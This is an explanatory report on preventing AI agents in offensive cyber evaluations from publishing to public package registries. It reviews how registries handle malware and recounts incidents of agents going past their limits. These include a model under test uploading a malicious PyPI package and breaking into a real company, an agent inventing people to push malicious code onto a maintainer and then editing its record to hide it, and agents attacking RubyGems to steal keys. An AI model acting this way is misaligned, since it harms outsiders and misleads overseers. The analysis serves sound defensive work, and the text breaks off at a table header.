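# Keeping offensive cyber evaluations off public package registries

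## Package registries and why cyber evaluations use them

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. The model works as an agent, issuing commands on a machine, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for many hours without human intervention. Like a human attacker, it relies on software that other people wrote, much of it from package registries. These are public services, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and RubyGems for Ruby, where anyone can install code and almost anyone can publish it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent under test that published a harmful package on PyPI, where strangers' machines installed it. Evaluators therefore need to let the agent install packages while preventing it from publishing its own to public registries.

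### How a package reaches its users

A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a description of how to install it. *The Packaging Flow*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, describes how a package gets from its author to its users. The author adds a configuration file to the source code, uses a build tool to create one or more files for distribution, and uploads those files to the registry. A user can then type `pip install` and the package's name, and pip, the standard Python installer, downloads one of the files and puts its contents where Python can import them.

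Uploading a package to PyPI requires an account with an email address and, since January 2024, two-factor authentication. The account holder needs a second login factor besides a password before uploading anything or creating an API token, a secret string that lets a program upload on the account's behalf. In June 2024, PyPI blocked all outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses because a malware campaign had used them to register accounts in bulk. PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) describes the replacement for that block, an outside service that checks whether a new address is disposable. In about a month, PyPI blocked 62 disposable domains and rejected more than 120 attempts to use a throwaway address at an otherwise valid domain. These requirements make bulk registration harder, but they do not establish who the account holder is or whether the holder is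 a person, and they do not include a review of the code.

After the upload, the new release appears in the registry's index, a machine-readable list of available packages and versions that installers check (PyPI's is also called the "simple API"). Anyone who types the package's name can then install it, as can any program that has the name in a configuration file, even if nobody has announced or recommended the package.

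Most packages depend on others, which are listed in their metadata. pip installs those too, along with their own dependencies, so one command can install dozens of packages whose names the user has never seen. Companies also have build servers that repeat such installations automatically. Unless the user has fixed the exact versions in a lock file, each repeat may bring in new code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns of this after attackers put credential-stealing code into new releases of two established packages, litellm and telnyx.

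### Code that runs during installation

Installing a Python package sometimes only copies files, but it can also run code that came with the package. Python packages come in two formats. A wheel contains finished files that pip only has to unpack. A source distribution contains source code, which pip has to build on the user's machine by running the build tool that the package specifies. For older-style packages, pip's documentation explains, this means running `setup.py`, a Python program included in the package. This program is normally there to compile parts written in another language, such as C, but it can also read the user's files and send them elsewhere. Code that runs during installation, before anyone has used the package, is called install-time code.

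Preferring wheels reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because pip falls back on the source distribution when it finds no wheel that suits the user's machine. *Python Package Installation Attacks*, a post on the security company Veracode's blog, also points out that a harmless wheel can still depend on a package available only as source. One such dependency anywhere in the tree is enough to run a stranger's code.

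On npm, the equivalent is a set of scripts that a package can have the installer run before, during or after installation. Until 2026, npm ran every dependency's scripts automatically. According to GitHub (2026), which owns npm, this helps malware spread faster because attackers need not wait for somebody's program to call the malicious code. Several popular packages legitimately need their scripts, which is presumably why the old default lasted so long. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, runs the scripts only if the user approves them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change protects only people who have upgraded. Harmful code in the body of a package still runs as soon as somebody uses it, and nothing has changed for Python's source distributions.

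A malicious package here is one whose code harms or spies on the machine that installs or runs it. If that code runs during installation, someone who installs the package by mistake and deletes it a minute later has already run the malicious code.

### Checking before and after upload

PyPI had more than a million users and over 700,000 projects at the start of 2026, as its support specialist Maria (2026) reports in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*. A project is a name on the registry with a series of releases, each made up of one or more files. In its review of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and more than 3.9 million new files, or about seven files a minute. By the spring of 2026, PyPI put new projects at roughly 700–800 a day, about double the average for 2025 if it counted both in the same way.

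Some of the growth probably comes from AI-written software. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), by the developer of a detector for malicious Python code, reports that the weekly number of published package versions has risen by 30% since 2025 and attributes the rise to AI. A new version of an existing project raises the version count but not the project count, so the two growth figures need not agree.

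Traffic in the other direction is far larger. PyPI served 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, an average of 81,000 a second. An installer may make several requests to look up and fetch one package, but the figure gives an idea of how many machines are contacting PyPI at any moment.

PyPI receives seven files a minute, too many for anyone to read carefully, and it does not try to review them all by hand. Its maintainers deliberately keep the barriers to publishing low, so that a student can release a first library as easily as a company can release a product. A few early automatic checks flag new project names that look like misspellings of well-known ones (a trick called typosquatting) and reject certain dangerous archive files. The search for malicious code mostly happens after publication, when outside researchers scan new uploads and report what they find. PyPI usually acts on a report within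 a day, but anyone can install the package until then.

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project, with a deceptive name or some plan for persuading people to install it. The attack on litellm and telnyx was unusual because it used projects people already trusted. Like an ordinary malware author, an AI agent with a new account can create projects but can't control established ones unless it has obtained someone else's credentials.

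npm no longer fits this picture. Since July 2026 it has scanned each new package before anyone can install it, a change that GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) sets out. The scan typically takes about five minutes, sometimes 15 or more, and npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. GitHub promises only to block the malware it can detect. It also has to deal with honest security tools that resemble malware, and it now requires their maintainers to declare them and to include a written disclosure of what they do. An evaluator should not lean on this scan. It gives a harmful upload some chance of failing, and nobody has published how large that chance is for a package that an AI agent wrote for one particular task.

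### What offensive cyber evaluations measure

AI developers and government institutes test models for offensive skill before release to find out what an attacker could do with them and to decide which safeguards they need. The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from human security competitions. In Anthropic's description, the model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a secret, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either gets the flag or doesn't. Testers don't prescribe a method because they want to see which routes the model finds. Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and has since added benchmarks that test whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities.

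A cyber range is a larger exercise set in a simulated network of machines. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) distinguishes ranges from single challenges by the length of the attack. In a range, the agent must map the network, find a weak point, exploit it, gain higher privileges and move on to the next machine. The formats overlap, since a range can also end in a flag. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an exercise in which agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, according to OpenAI (2026), whose models took part.

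In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic (2026) estimated that the capture-the-flag runs involved each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is ample time to try things the designers never thought of. The designers also fill these environments with realistic detail, such as plausible company names and internal documents, because testing a model on a bare target would reveal little about how it performs against real organisations. With this realism, an agent that does reach a real system may have trouble telling it from a simulated one.

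Released models normally come with cyber safeguards, which are filters that detect and block prohibited cyber activity. Evaluators often switch these off because, with the filters on, a model that can break into a bank and one that can't might both score zero, and the test would measure the filters instead of the models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the practice common and says its purpose is to assess "the maximum capability of models". In its July account of a test in which models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) likewise says that it estimates maximal capability without the filters it uses in production.

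Switching off the filters does not by itself remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The models in Anthropic's incidents kept that training, while OpenAI ran its models with reduced refusals as well as without filters. The training's value in this setting is doubtful, though, because the task itself is an instruction to attack. Anthropic says that running without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and it judges that the filters on its released models would have blocked what happened. If that is right, the tests lacked a barrier that ordinary customers' use has, even though the models were instructed to break into something, so the isolation of the test environment has to make up for the missing filters.

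### Read access and write access

An agent in such a test may use a registry for two purposes. The first is to get tools, which requires only read access, the ability to look up and download packages without an account. An agent that lacks a standard library for handling network traffic may spend hours rewriting it, or fail for a reason that has little to do with its skill at breaking into systems. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI allowed much less, and let its agents install packages only through an internal proxy that fetched copies from the registries. Read access also carries risk, since OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in that proxy.

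The agent may also try to publish packages. Publishing requires write access, meaning an account and upload credentials, and it puts outsiders at greater risk than downloading does. A test has no reason to grant write access to a public registry. If the scenario involves planting a package, the intended target is a simulated machine, which can install from a registry inside the test environment. But an open internet connection makes both downloads and uploads possible, and a tester thinking only of downloads can easily overlook uploads, leaving PyPI's sign-up process as the only barrier to them.

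An upload to a public registry is worse than an attack on one wrong machine. Suppose an agent is told to break into a simulated haulage company, but in one run it gets the address wrong and attacks the web server of a real dental practice. This is a serious failure, but there is only one victim, the log of the run contains its address, and the attack ends when the tester stops the agent.

In another run, the agent uploads a package called `haulage-sync` to PyPI. It intends the package for a single simulated server, but the install-time code sends back passwords from any machine that installs it. A student looking for a library with a similar name installs it, as do a build server whose configuration happens to list that name and a security company's scanner that installs new uploads to inspect them. Even if the tester stops the agent, the package stays on PyPI and other machines keep installing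 it until someone removes it. The log shows the upload and perhaps some incoming passwords, but the tester may not be able to tell whose they are.

The damage in the second run depends on who installs the package and how long it stays up. The skill of the attack and the agent's intended target hardly matter. The same was true of the real case on PyPI. One of the machines that ran the package belonged to a security company, and the model took that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic writes that the model had not known the company existed when it uploaded the package.

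## Test agents that published to real registries

The package on PyPI came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic was testing on a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic learned of it only in July 2026, when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two related cases then became public. In August, AISI reported that an agent under test had offered malicious code to a real open-source project, and in September three researchers traced a flood of packages on RubyGems to agents run by OpenAI. The OpenAI agents were apparently looking up information on the web rather than taking a cyber evaluation. Their case is therefore weak evidence of how often offensive tests go wrong, but it shows what agents can do with a registry when their task has nothing to do with packages.

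### The package on PyPI

Anthropic's prompt told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The test environment came from Irregular, an outside company that builds cyber evaluations, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a route to the internet open. Anthropic says neither company knew this until July. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, so neither the prompt nor the environment restricted it from reaching real systems.

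Early in the run, the model found a document that looked like a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers. The instructions told staff to install a Python package from PyPI, but no package of that name existed there. The model inferred that if it registered the name and uploaded malicious code, the company's simulated machines would install the code automatically. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended this solution, but finds it plausible that they did. If so, the exercise required a registry to publish to, and the model used a real one.

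Anthropic numbered the model's actions, 1,881 in all, and published a timeline of the main stretches:

| Action | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it had found in the task |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI |
| 85–560 | Tried to meet PyPI's requirements for an account |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which outside machines began to install |
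| 1,456–1,560 | Collected credentials and used them against a real company |
| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

The model took more than 1,300 actions, about 70% of the run, between deciding to publish the package and first publishing it. PyPI's sign-up process delayed it considerably but didn't keep it out, and at one point the model looked for money to meet a sign-up requirement. If the actions took roughly equal time, a person watching a ten-hour run, about the shortest in Anthropic's incidents, would have had about seven hours to stop it before the first publication.

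The model published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside machines ran it before PyPI's automated security systems took it down, about an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, whose scanners install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. One scanner leaked its owner's credentials during installation, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

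Ordinary developers, the main concern, seem to have been unaffected. The package's name probably helped, since only a fictional company had a reason to install it. Removing the package did not solve the problem for the company whose scanner leaked credentials, because stolen credentials work until someone changes them.

The model did consider that PyPI might be real. At action 81 it wrote that the bot protection on the registration page "smells like the REAL internet", and that if so, publishing the package would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that PyPI was simulated, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When the scanners started to install its package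 some 1,300 actions later, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic has explained this episode twice, and the explanations differ. The first, on 30 July, also covered two other incidents from tests by the same partner. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its simulated target and, in four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name. In the other, an internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, then looked for a replacement and broke into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. Anthropic judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test.

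There was a reasonable case for that judgement. The prompt had told the models they were offline, and a convincing target was weak evidence to the contrary because the exercise was designed to look real. The models kept to their assigned task and never tried to escape the test for its own sake. The research model, the most recent of the three, stopped on its own once it realised it had broken into a real company, which Anthropic took as grounds for "cautious optimism". Even in July, though, Anthropic thought the effort Mythos 5 put into its PyPI account fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

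In July, Anthropic based its view of what the models believed on their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before each action. In that text, Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic no longer assumed that such statements showed what the models believed. It attributed the incidents to two faults in the models, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and recklessness means being willing to continue a task even when this could do harm.

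Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted incoming evidence that way in three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

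This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the fresh copies were asked an explicit question and had not read a prompt assuring them that there was no internet. A careful human tester given the same assurance would also at first explain away the occasional realistic detail. But Mythos 5 kept accepting the assurance through more than a thousand actions' worth of contrary evidence and never tested it systematically, which is hard to defend. The research model at least ran lengthy tests, although it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

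Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time of publication. This decline suggests that the model had some grasp of the danger when it chose the plan and lost it while carrying the plan out, since one would expect a model that was mistaken from the beginning to give similar answers throughout. The figure rose back to about 40% after the software condensed the record for the second time to save space, so the model's long trail of earlier reasoning may have contributed to the decline.

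Other answers contradicted each other. When asked at action 81 how likely the target was to be real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When Anthropic challenged the model like this after it had admitted possible harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge harm (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic describes this last effect as not large, and the wording of such questions can change the answer, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of these numbers.

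Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that try to put it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support at best. It found no evidence that the model knew it was being dishonest. A test gave a stronger reason for the change of view. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the record with added signs of a real internet, the model largely carried on until a line of output explicitly stated that the host was real.

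The research model backed off in only 5.5% of similar re-runs, which removed much of the reason for July's optimism about it. Its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and its reasoning rarely addressed who had given permission.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which fits the July explanation better than the others do. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. During the run it tried to abandon the task seven more times, and it also broke into a third party's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and considers it the least worrying.

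The September assessment revises only part of the July report. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. The two explanations partly answer different questions, one about how the models reached the internet and the other about why they kept going once there. If the July explanation is right, a correct prompt would have removed most of the danger, because the models were acting sensibly on false information. Under the September explanation, it might not have, and an evaluator can't count on a model to notice that the isolation has failed and stop.

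The September account seems better supported, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic later built a simulated version of a misconfigured capture-the-flag task, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the simulation software actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was fake, which this time was true. Still, the results suggest that newer models could also cause an incident like the one on PyPI.

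Both explanations are Anthropic's own. The company has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its interpretation, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### The flood at RubyGems

On 12 May 2026 RubyGems closed its registry to new users. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced "a major malicious attack" with hundreds of packages, "mostly targeting us, but some carrying exploits". Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quotes Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the registry, describing it more mildly as a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" by newly created accounts. OODA Loop's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the attackers did not compromise any existing packages,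 so people installing established Ruby software were not getting altered code.

The registry reported on 13 May that the spam had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It let new users register again on 16 May, after four days. Security companies named the episode GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose. The packages were collecting public pages from British local council websites.

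Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) examined the packages that were still public and concluded, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, that a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents had written them. They date the earliest package to 5 May and count over 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May. Their total is about four times the number that RubyGems reported removing by 13 May. Some of the gap is due to comparing submissions with removals, but it is unclear what accounts for the rest. The activity resumed after sign-ups reopened, with five packages on 26 and 27 May and 83 on 18 June.

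Mythos 5 published its PyPI package so that a particular machine would install it, whereas the agents on RubyGems appear to have used the registry to run code on other people's servers and retrieve data. They appear to have used RubyDoc.info, a separate site that generates documentation for Ruby packages, in the same way. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists meeting calendars and agenda pages from Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark among the targets. The June batch tested ways to reach a dataset from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

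The agents were reportedly doing web lookup tasks, which involve finding a piece of information online. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, but one agent left a comment in its code describing the program as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs". "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, or smuggling data out.

Some agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through an unreported flaw in the registry's server. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, and Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempts succeeded. This was potentially the most dangerous part of the episode, because a key stolen from an established maintainer might have given access to packages that people already trusted.

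### Who wrote the RubyGems packages

The evidence for OpenAI's involvement varies in quality. Hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names, 15 give "oai" as their author, and one lists a contact address beginning with "openai". Anyone could have added these labels, and someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have had reason to. Kitts and colleagues also ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. They note that this doesn't show whose AI it was.

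A better argument is the overlap with a group of agents discovered earlier, which had taken over a disused German wiki in May. During timed web-lookup tasks, those agents used the wiki to ask each other for answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has confirmed that they were its own. The researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) say that the agents on RubyGems in June were after 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and that 1,397 of the packages mention a web-retrieval service the wiki agents had used heavily.

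Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity in files and methods the most convincing part of the case. That seems right, but the 49 shared files link the wiki only to the batch of 83 packages in June. The May flood targeted other files, mostly council documents, and the researchers connect it to the wiki because those files were similar in character and the retrieval methods were shared. The retrieval service is open to the public, so its use alone would prove little. An unrelated attacker could have chosen the same service, the same kind of obscure public document and the letters "oai" by coincidence, but that is hard to believe.

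OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in the May incident, as Constantin reports, which makes most of this argument unnecessary. It described their work as benign. RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages. The two statements are compatible because a registry can see accounts and uploads but not what kind of author is behind them, while OpenAI has its own records.

Looking up a council's meeting calendar is benign, but running code on a stranger's server to do it isn't, and neither is trying to take users' keys. The researchers had no access to the agents' chain of thought and say they don't know why the agents chose this approach. Without those records, we can't tell from OpenAI's description whether the agents mistook the registry for a permitted tool or knew they were getting around a restriction, although the word "malicious" in the Southwark comment suggests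 they knew.

### The code change offered to an open-source project

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the ranges, for a total of 122 runs, with access to the open internet and without the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

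Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs and in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These shares are weak estimates of how the models behave, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and reused them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

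In the most serious episode, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change but a maintainer must accept it before it becomes part of the software. The agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

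The agent also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment and came to no harm. AISI has found no resulting real-world damage, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

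This attempt targeted an existing open-source project rather than adding a new package to a registry, but an accepted change can reach the same people. The project's users get the new code when they install the next release, and they have more reason to trust it than a package from an unknown account. The attempt failed because the project's owner could refuse the change, whereas Mythos 5 published its PyPI package without needing anyone's approval once it had an account. If the change had been accepted, it would probably have done more damage than the PyPI package.

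The AISI case also bears on the dispute over Anthropic's explanations, because it shows that a false statement in the prompt can't be the whole explanation for the model's conduct. AISI's agents had internet access for downloading tools, so they can hardly have believed they were offline. Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders, and it was more deceptive than in Anthropic's test, where it didn't try to hide what it had done. This doesn't establish that the model knew it was harming real people. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed and it can't yet tell when, or whether, the agent understood that its actions were real.

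AISI's setup also contributed, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break rules, and Anthropic's incidents, which involved missing and unreachable targets, support this. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so repairing the task would not have prevented all of the misbehaviour.

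### How the agents got their access

In Anthropic's test, the agent had internet access by mistake. Both companies intended the environment to be sealed and thought it was. Such a mistake is dangerous partly because testers who believe an agent is offline have little reason to watch for uploads. Anthropic also told the model in its prompt that it was offline, and the model then treated the real internet as part of the simulation. Checking the connection before the run would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic lists such a check, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

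OpenAI's agents on RubyGems needed web access because their job was to find things online. As far as outsiders can reconstruct, they used that access in a way nobody had planned for. Uploads are even easier to overlook here than in a cyber evaluation, because someone setting up a lookup task may not think of package registries at all. Of the cases here, this one applies most widely, because it could happen to teams that have never run a cyber evaluation and see no reason to guard against one going wrong.

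AISI granted access on purpose, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's own misconfiguration. AISI wanted to know what the models could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, and it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. AISI also did not instruct the agents to stay away from outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

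These causes look similar at the network level. In each case, an agent could send data to a public service that accepts contributions from strangers, and the evaluator had no technical control that let the agent download tools but blocked it from publishing them. An evaluator who checks only for misconfiguration would catch Anthropic's problem but miss AISI's, because AISI's environment was configured as intended.

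Mythos 5 was behind both the PyPI package and nearly all of AISI's unsanctioned actions, so choosing a better-behaved model would very likely have reduced the harm. But evaluators cannot choose on that basis, because they test new models to learn how they behave. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. Mythos 5 also does not account for the RubyGems packages, which came from another company's agents on ordinary research tasks.

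In response, AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, as it had already done in all its other evaluations. Internet access used to be the default in the ranges but now needs a justification each time.

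## How long malicious packages stay available

PyPI took down Mythos 5's package about an hour after it was published. Other malicious packages have stayed up longer, in one case for years. A package's exposure window is the time from its upload until nobody can install it from the registry.

The exposure window consists of two delays. The reporting delay runs from the upload to the first report of a problem. The response delay runs from that report until the registry removes the package or quarantines it, blocking installation during a review. When attackers put malicious code into a release of telnyx in 2026, the reporting delay was 1 hour 45 minutes and the response delay 1 hour 57 minutes, according to PyPI. The exposure window was 3 hours 42 minutes, about an hour longer than for the litellm release in the same series of attacks.

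A registry can cut the response delay with more staff or automation. It has less influence over the reporting delay, which depends mostly on outsiders finding the package and recognising what it does.

### How PyPI handles a suspect package

PyPI gives trusted outside researchers an API for reporting what their scanners find. Other users can log in and click a "Report project as malware" button on the project's page. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that requiring a login helps PyPI track reports and prevent abuse.

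The trusted reporters are a small group. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the engineer's first year, counts 498 reports through the button and 403 through the interface from March 2024 onwards. By the time of the review, 76 reporters had contacted PyPI, and three of them had submitted more than 200 reports each. If those three had stopped scanning, a lot of malware would presumably have stayed up longer.

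Until August 2024, a PyPI administrator's main tool for responding to a credible report was deleting the whole project. Deletion is almost impossible to reverse, so a mistake could destroy an honest developer's work. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an alternative, quarantine, which hides the project from the index that installers consult and stops the owner from changing it. An administrator can later restore the project, or delete it and often ban reuse of its name. PyPI kept the controls simple enough to use from a phone because reports often arrive at night or during holidays.

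By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects, restored only one and deleted the rest. The restored project's owner had obfuscated its code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and corrected this when asked. This record makes it reasonable to quarantine first and investigate afterwards, although a person had looked at each of these projects before quarantining it.

PyPI then set out to remove the wait for that person. In 2024 it proposed automatically quarantining a project once two trusted reporters, or one trusted reporter and one ordinary user, had flagged it. PyPI now has an automatic system that gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters, and this system quarantined telnyx. PyPI's account of the attack doesn't give the exact threshold.

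Even so, telnyx stayed up for almost two hours after the first report, probably because the system needed other reports to confirm it. Requiring more than one protects honest projects from a mistaken or spiteful report, but it also means that a package flagged by only one scanner stays up until an administrator acts.

### Response times at PyPI

In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The remaining 8%, at least 160 reports, took more than a day, and a few complicated cases took up to four days.

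These figures measure only the time from the first report to removal. If a malicious package went unnoticed for six months and an administrator deleted it three hours after it was first reported, PyPI would count that report among the 66%, even though the package had been available all that time. Reading "92% within 24 hours" as the chance that an agent's package will be gone by the next day assumes that somebody reports it immediately.

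Most of the response delay seems to be waiting time. In the year to mid-2024, PyPI administrators resolved over 90% of issues in under 24 hours, and more than 95% of those took less than a minute of work. PyPI had no round-the-clock team at the time, and one report that arrived around the 4 July holiday weekend waited just over four days.

According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI still had only one full-time safety employee at the time of PyCon US 2026, supported by a handful of volunteer administrators. Automatic quarantine should help most at night and at weekends. But evaluators tend to leave long runs going at those times, so an agent is more likely to publish something when both the evaluator and PyPI's administrators are away.

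### Removal times on npm and RubyGems

The best figures on individual npm releases come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks from between 2018 and 2026. In each, someone used a maintainer's stolen account or upload token to publish malicious versions of an existing package. The 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, produced 41 malicious releases.

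The 41 releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Within a day, 36 were gone. Four lasted longer, up to two and a half days, and the removal time of the remaining one is unknown. Santos-Grueiro found an exact removal time for only 17 releases and an upper limit for another 20, so the true median may be shorter.

An agent's package could easily last longer than these did. The sample includes axios, a JavaScript library that many programs depend on, and people notice when a popular package starts behaving oddly. A new package with an obscure name has few users to report problems, so its discovery depends almost entirely on scanners. The sample also includes only publicly documented attacks, which probably skews it towards attacks that were caught quickly.

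In Santos-Grueiro's larger count of npm attacks, some malicious versions went longer without a public warning. The count covers 4,229 malicious versions of established packages listed in GitHub's database of security advisories (public warnings about particular versions) between April 2023 and September 2026. An advisory existed within a day of release for 76% of the versions, within a week for 83% and within 30 days for 90%, which leaves about 420 versions without one after 30 days. npm often removes a version before the advisory appears, so these delays overstate how long the versions stayed available.

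GitHub defends a default three-day delay on dependency updates by saying that it takes users "past the window where most of these attacks live", as quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. That fits the 41 releases, of which 40 were removed within three days and one has no known removal time. It fits the advisories less well, since 17% of versions still had no advisory after a week.

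Nearly all this evidence predates July 2026, when npm began scanning packages before publishing them. Malware that the scan recognises should now never become available on npm, but the older figures remain the best guide to how long malware stays up if the scan misses it.

None of the 12 attacks involved RubyGems, so the flood of packages from OpenAI's agents is more informative about how long malicious packages stay available there. RubyGems was actively fighting the campaign and removed hundreds of packages within about two days of the main wave, but it missed some of the agents' packages, which were still public when Kitts and colleagues examined them four months later.

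### Packages that nobody reports

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon Web Services credentials. It appeared in March 2021 and was discovered in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. Almost all of its exposure window of about three years and eight months was reporting delay. A faster response from administrators would have made no difference, because they had no report to act on during that time.

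It is hard to tell how unusual this case was. A malicious package enters the statistics only when someone finds it, so the median of 3.1 hours excludes packages still undetected. PyPI reports that the total time malware spent on the index shrank during 2024, from months and days to hours and minutes. This is encouraging, but it too covers only projects that someone reported and PyPI removed.

An agent's package will probably be found sooner than the credential stealer was, because more companies now scan new uploads and an agent working on a test has no particular reason to disguise its code. But how long the package stays available depends on what the scanners recognise, which the evaluator can't control.

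### What detectors catch

Registries could shorten the reporting delay by running their own detectors on every upload. Three research groups have tested detectors on PyPI's live stream of new packages, which is harder than testing them on a prepared collection of known malware.

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on features such as how often the code calls security-sensitive functions. The operator can adjust how strictly it flags packages. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents MalGuard, which takes into account how central such functions are to the way a package works. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PyGuard, which compares the sequence of actions in a package with patterns from earlier malware and sends unclear cases to a language model.

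| Detector | Live uploads scanned | Malicious packages caught | False alarms |
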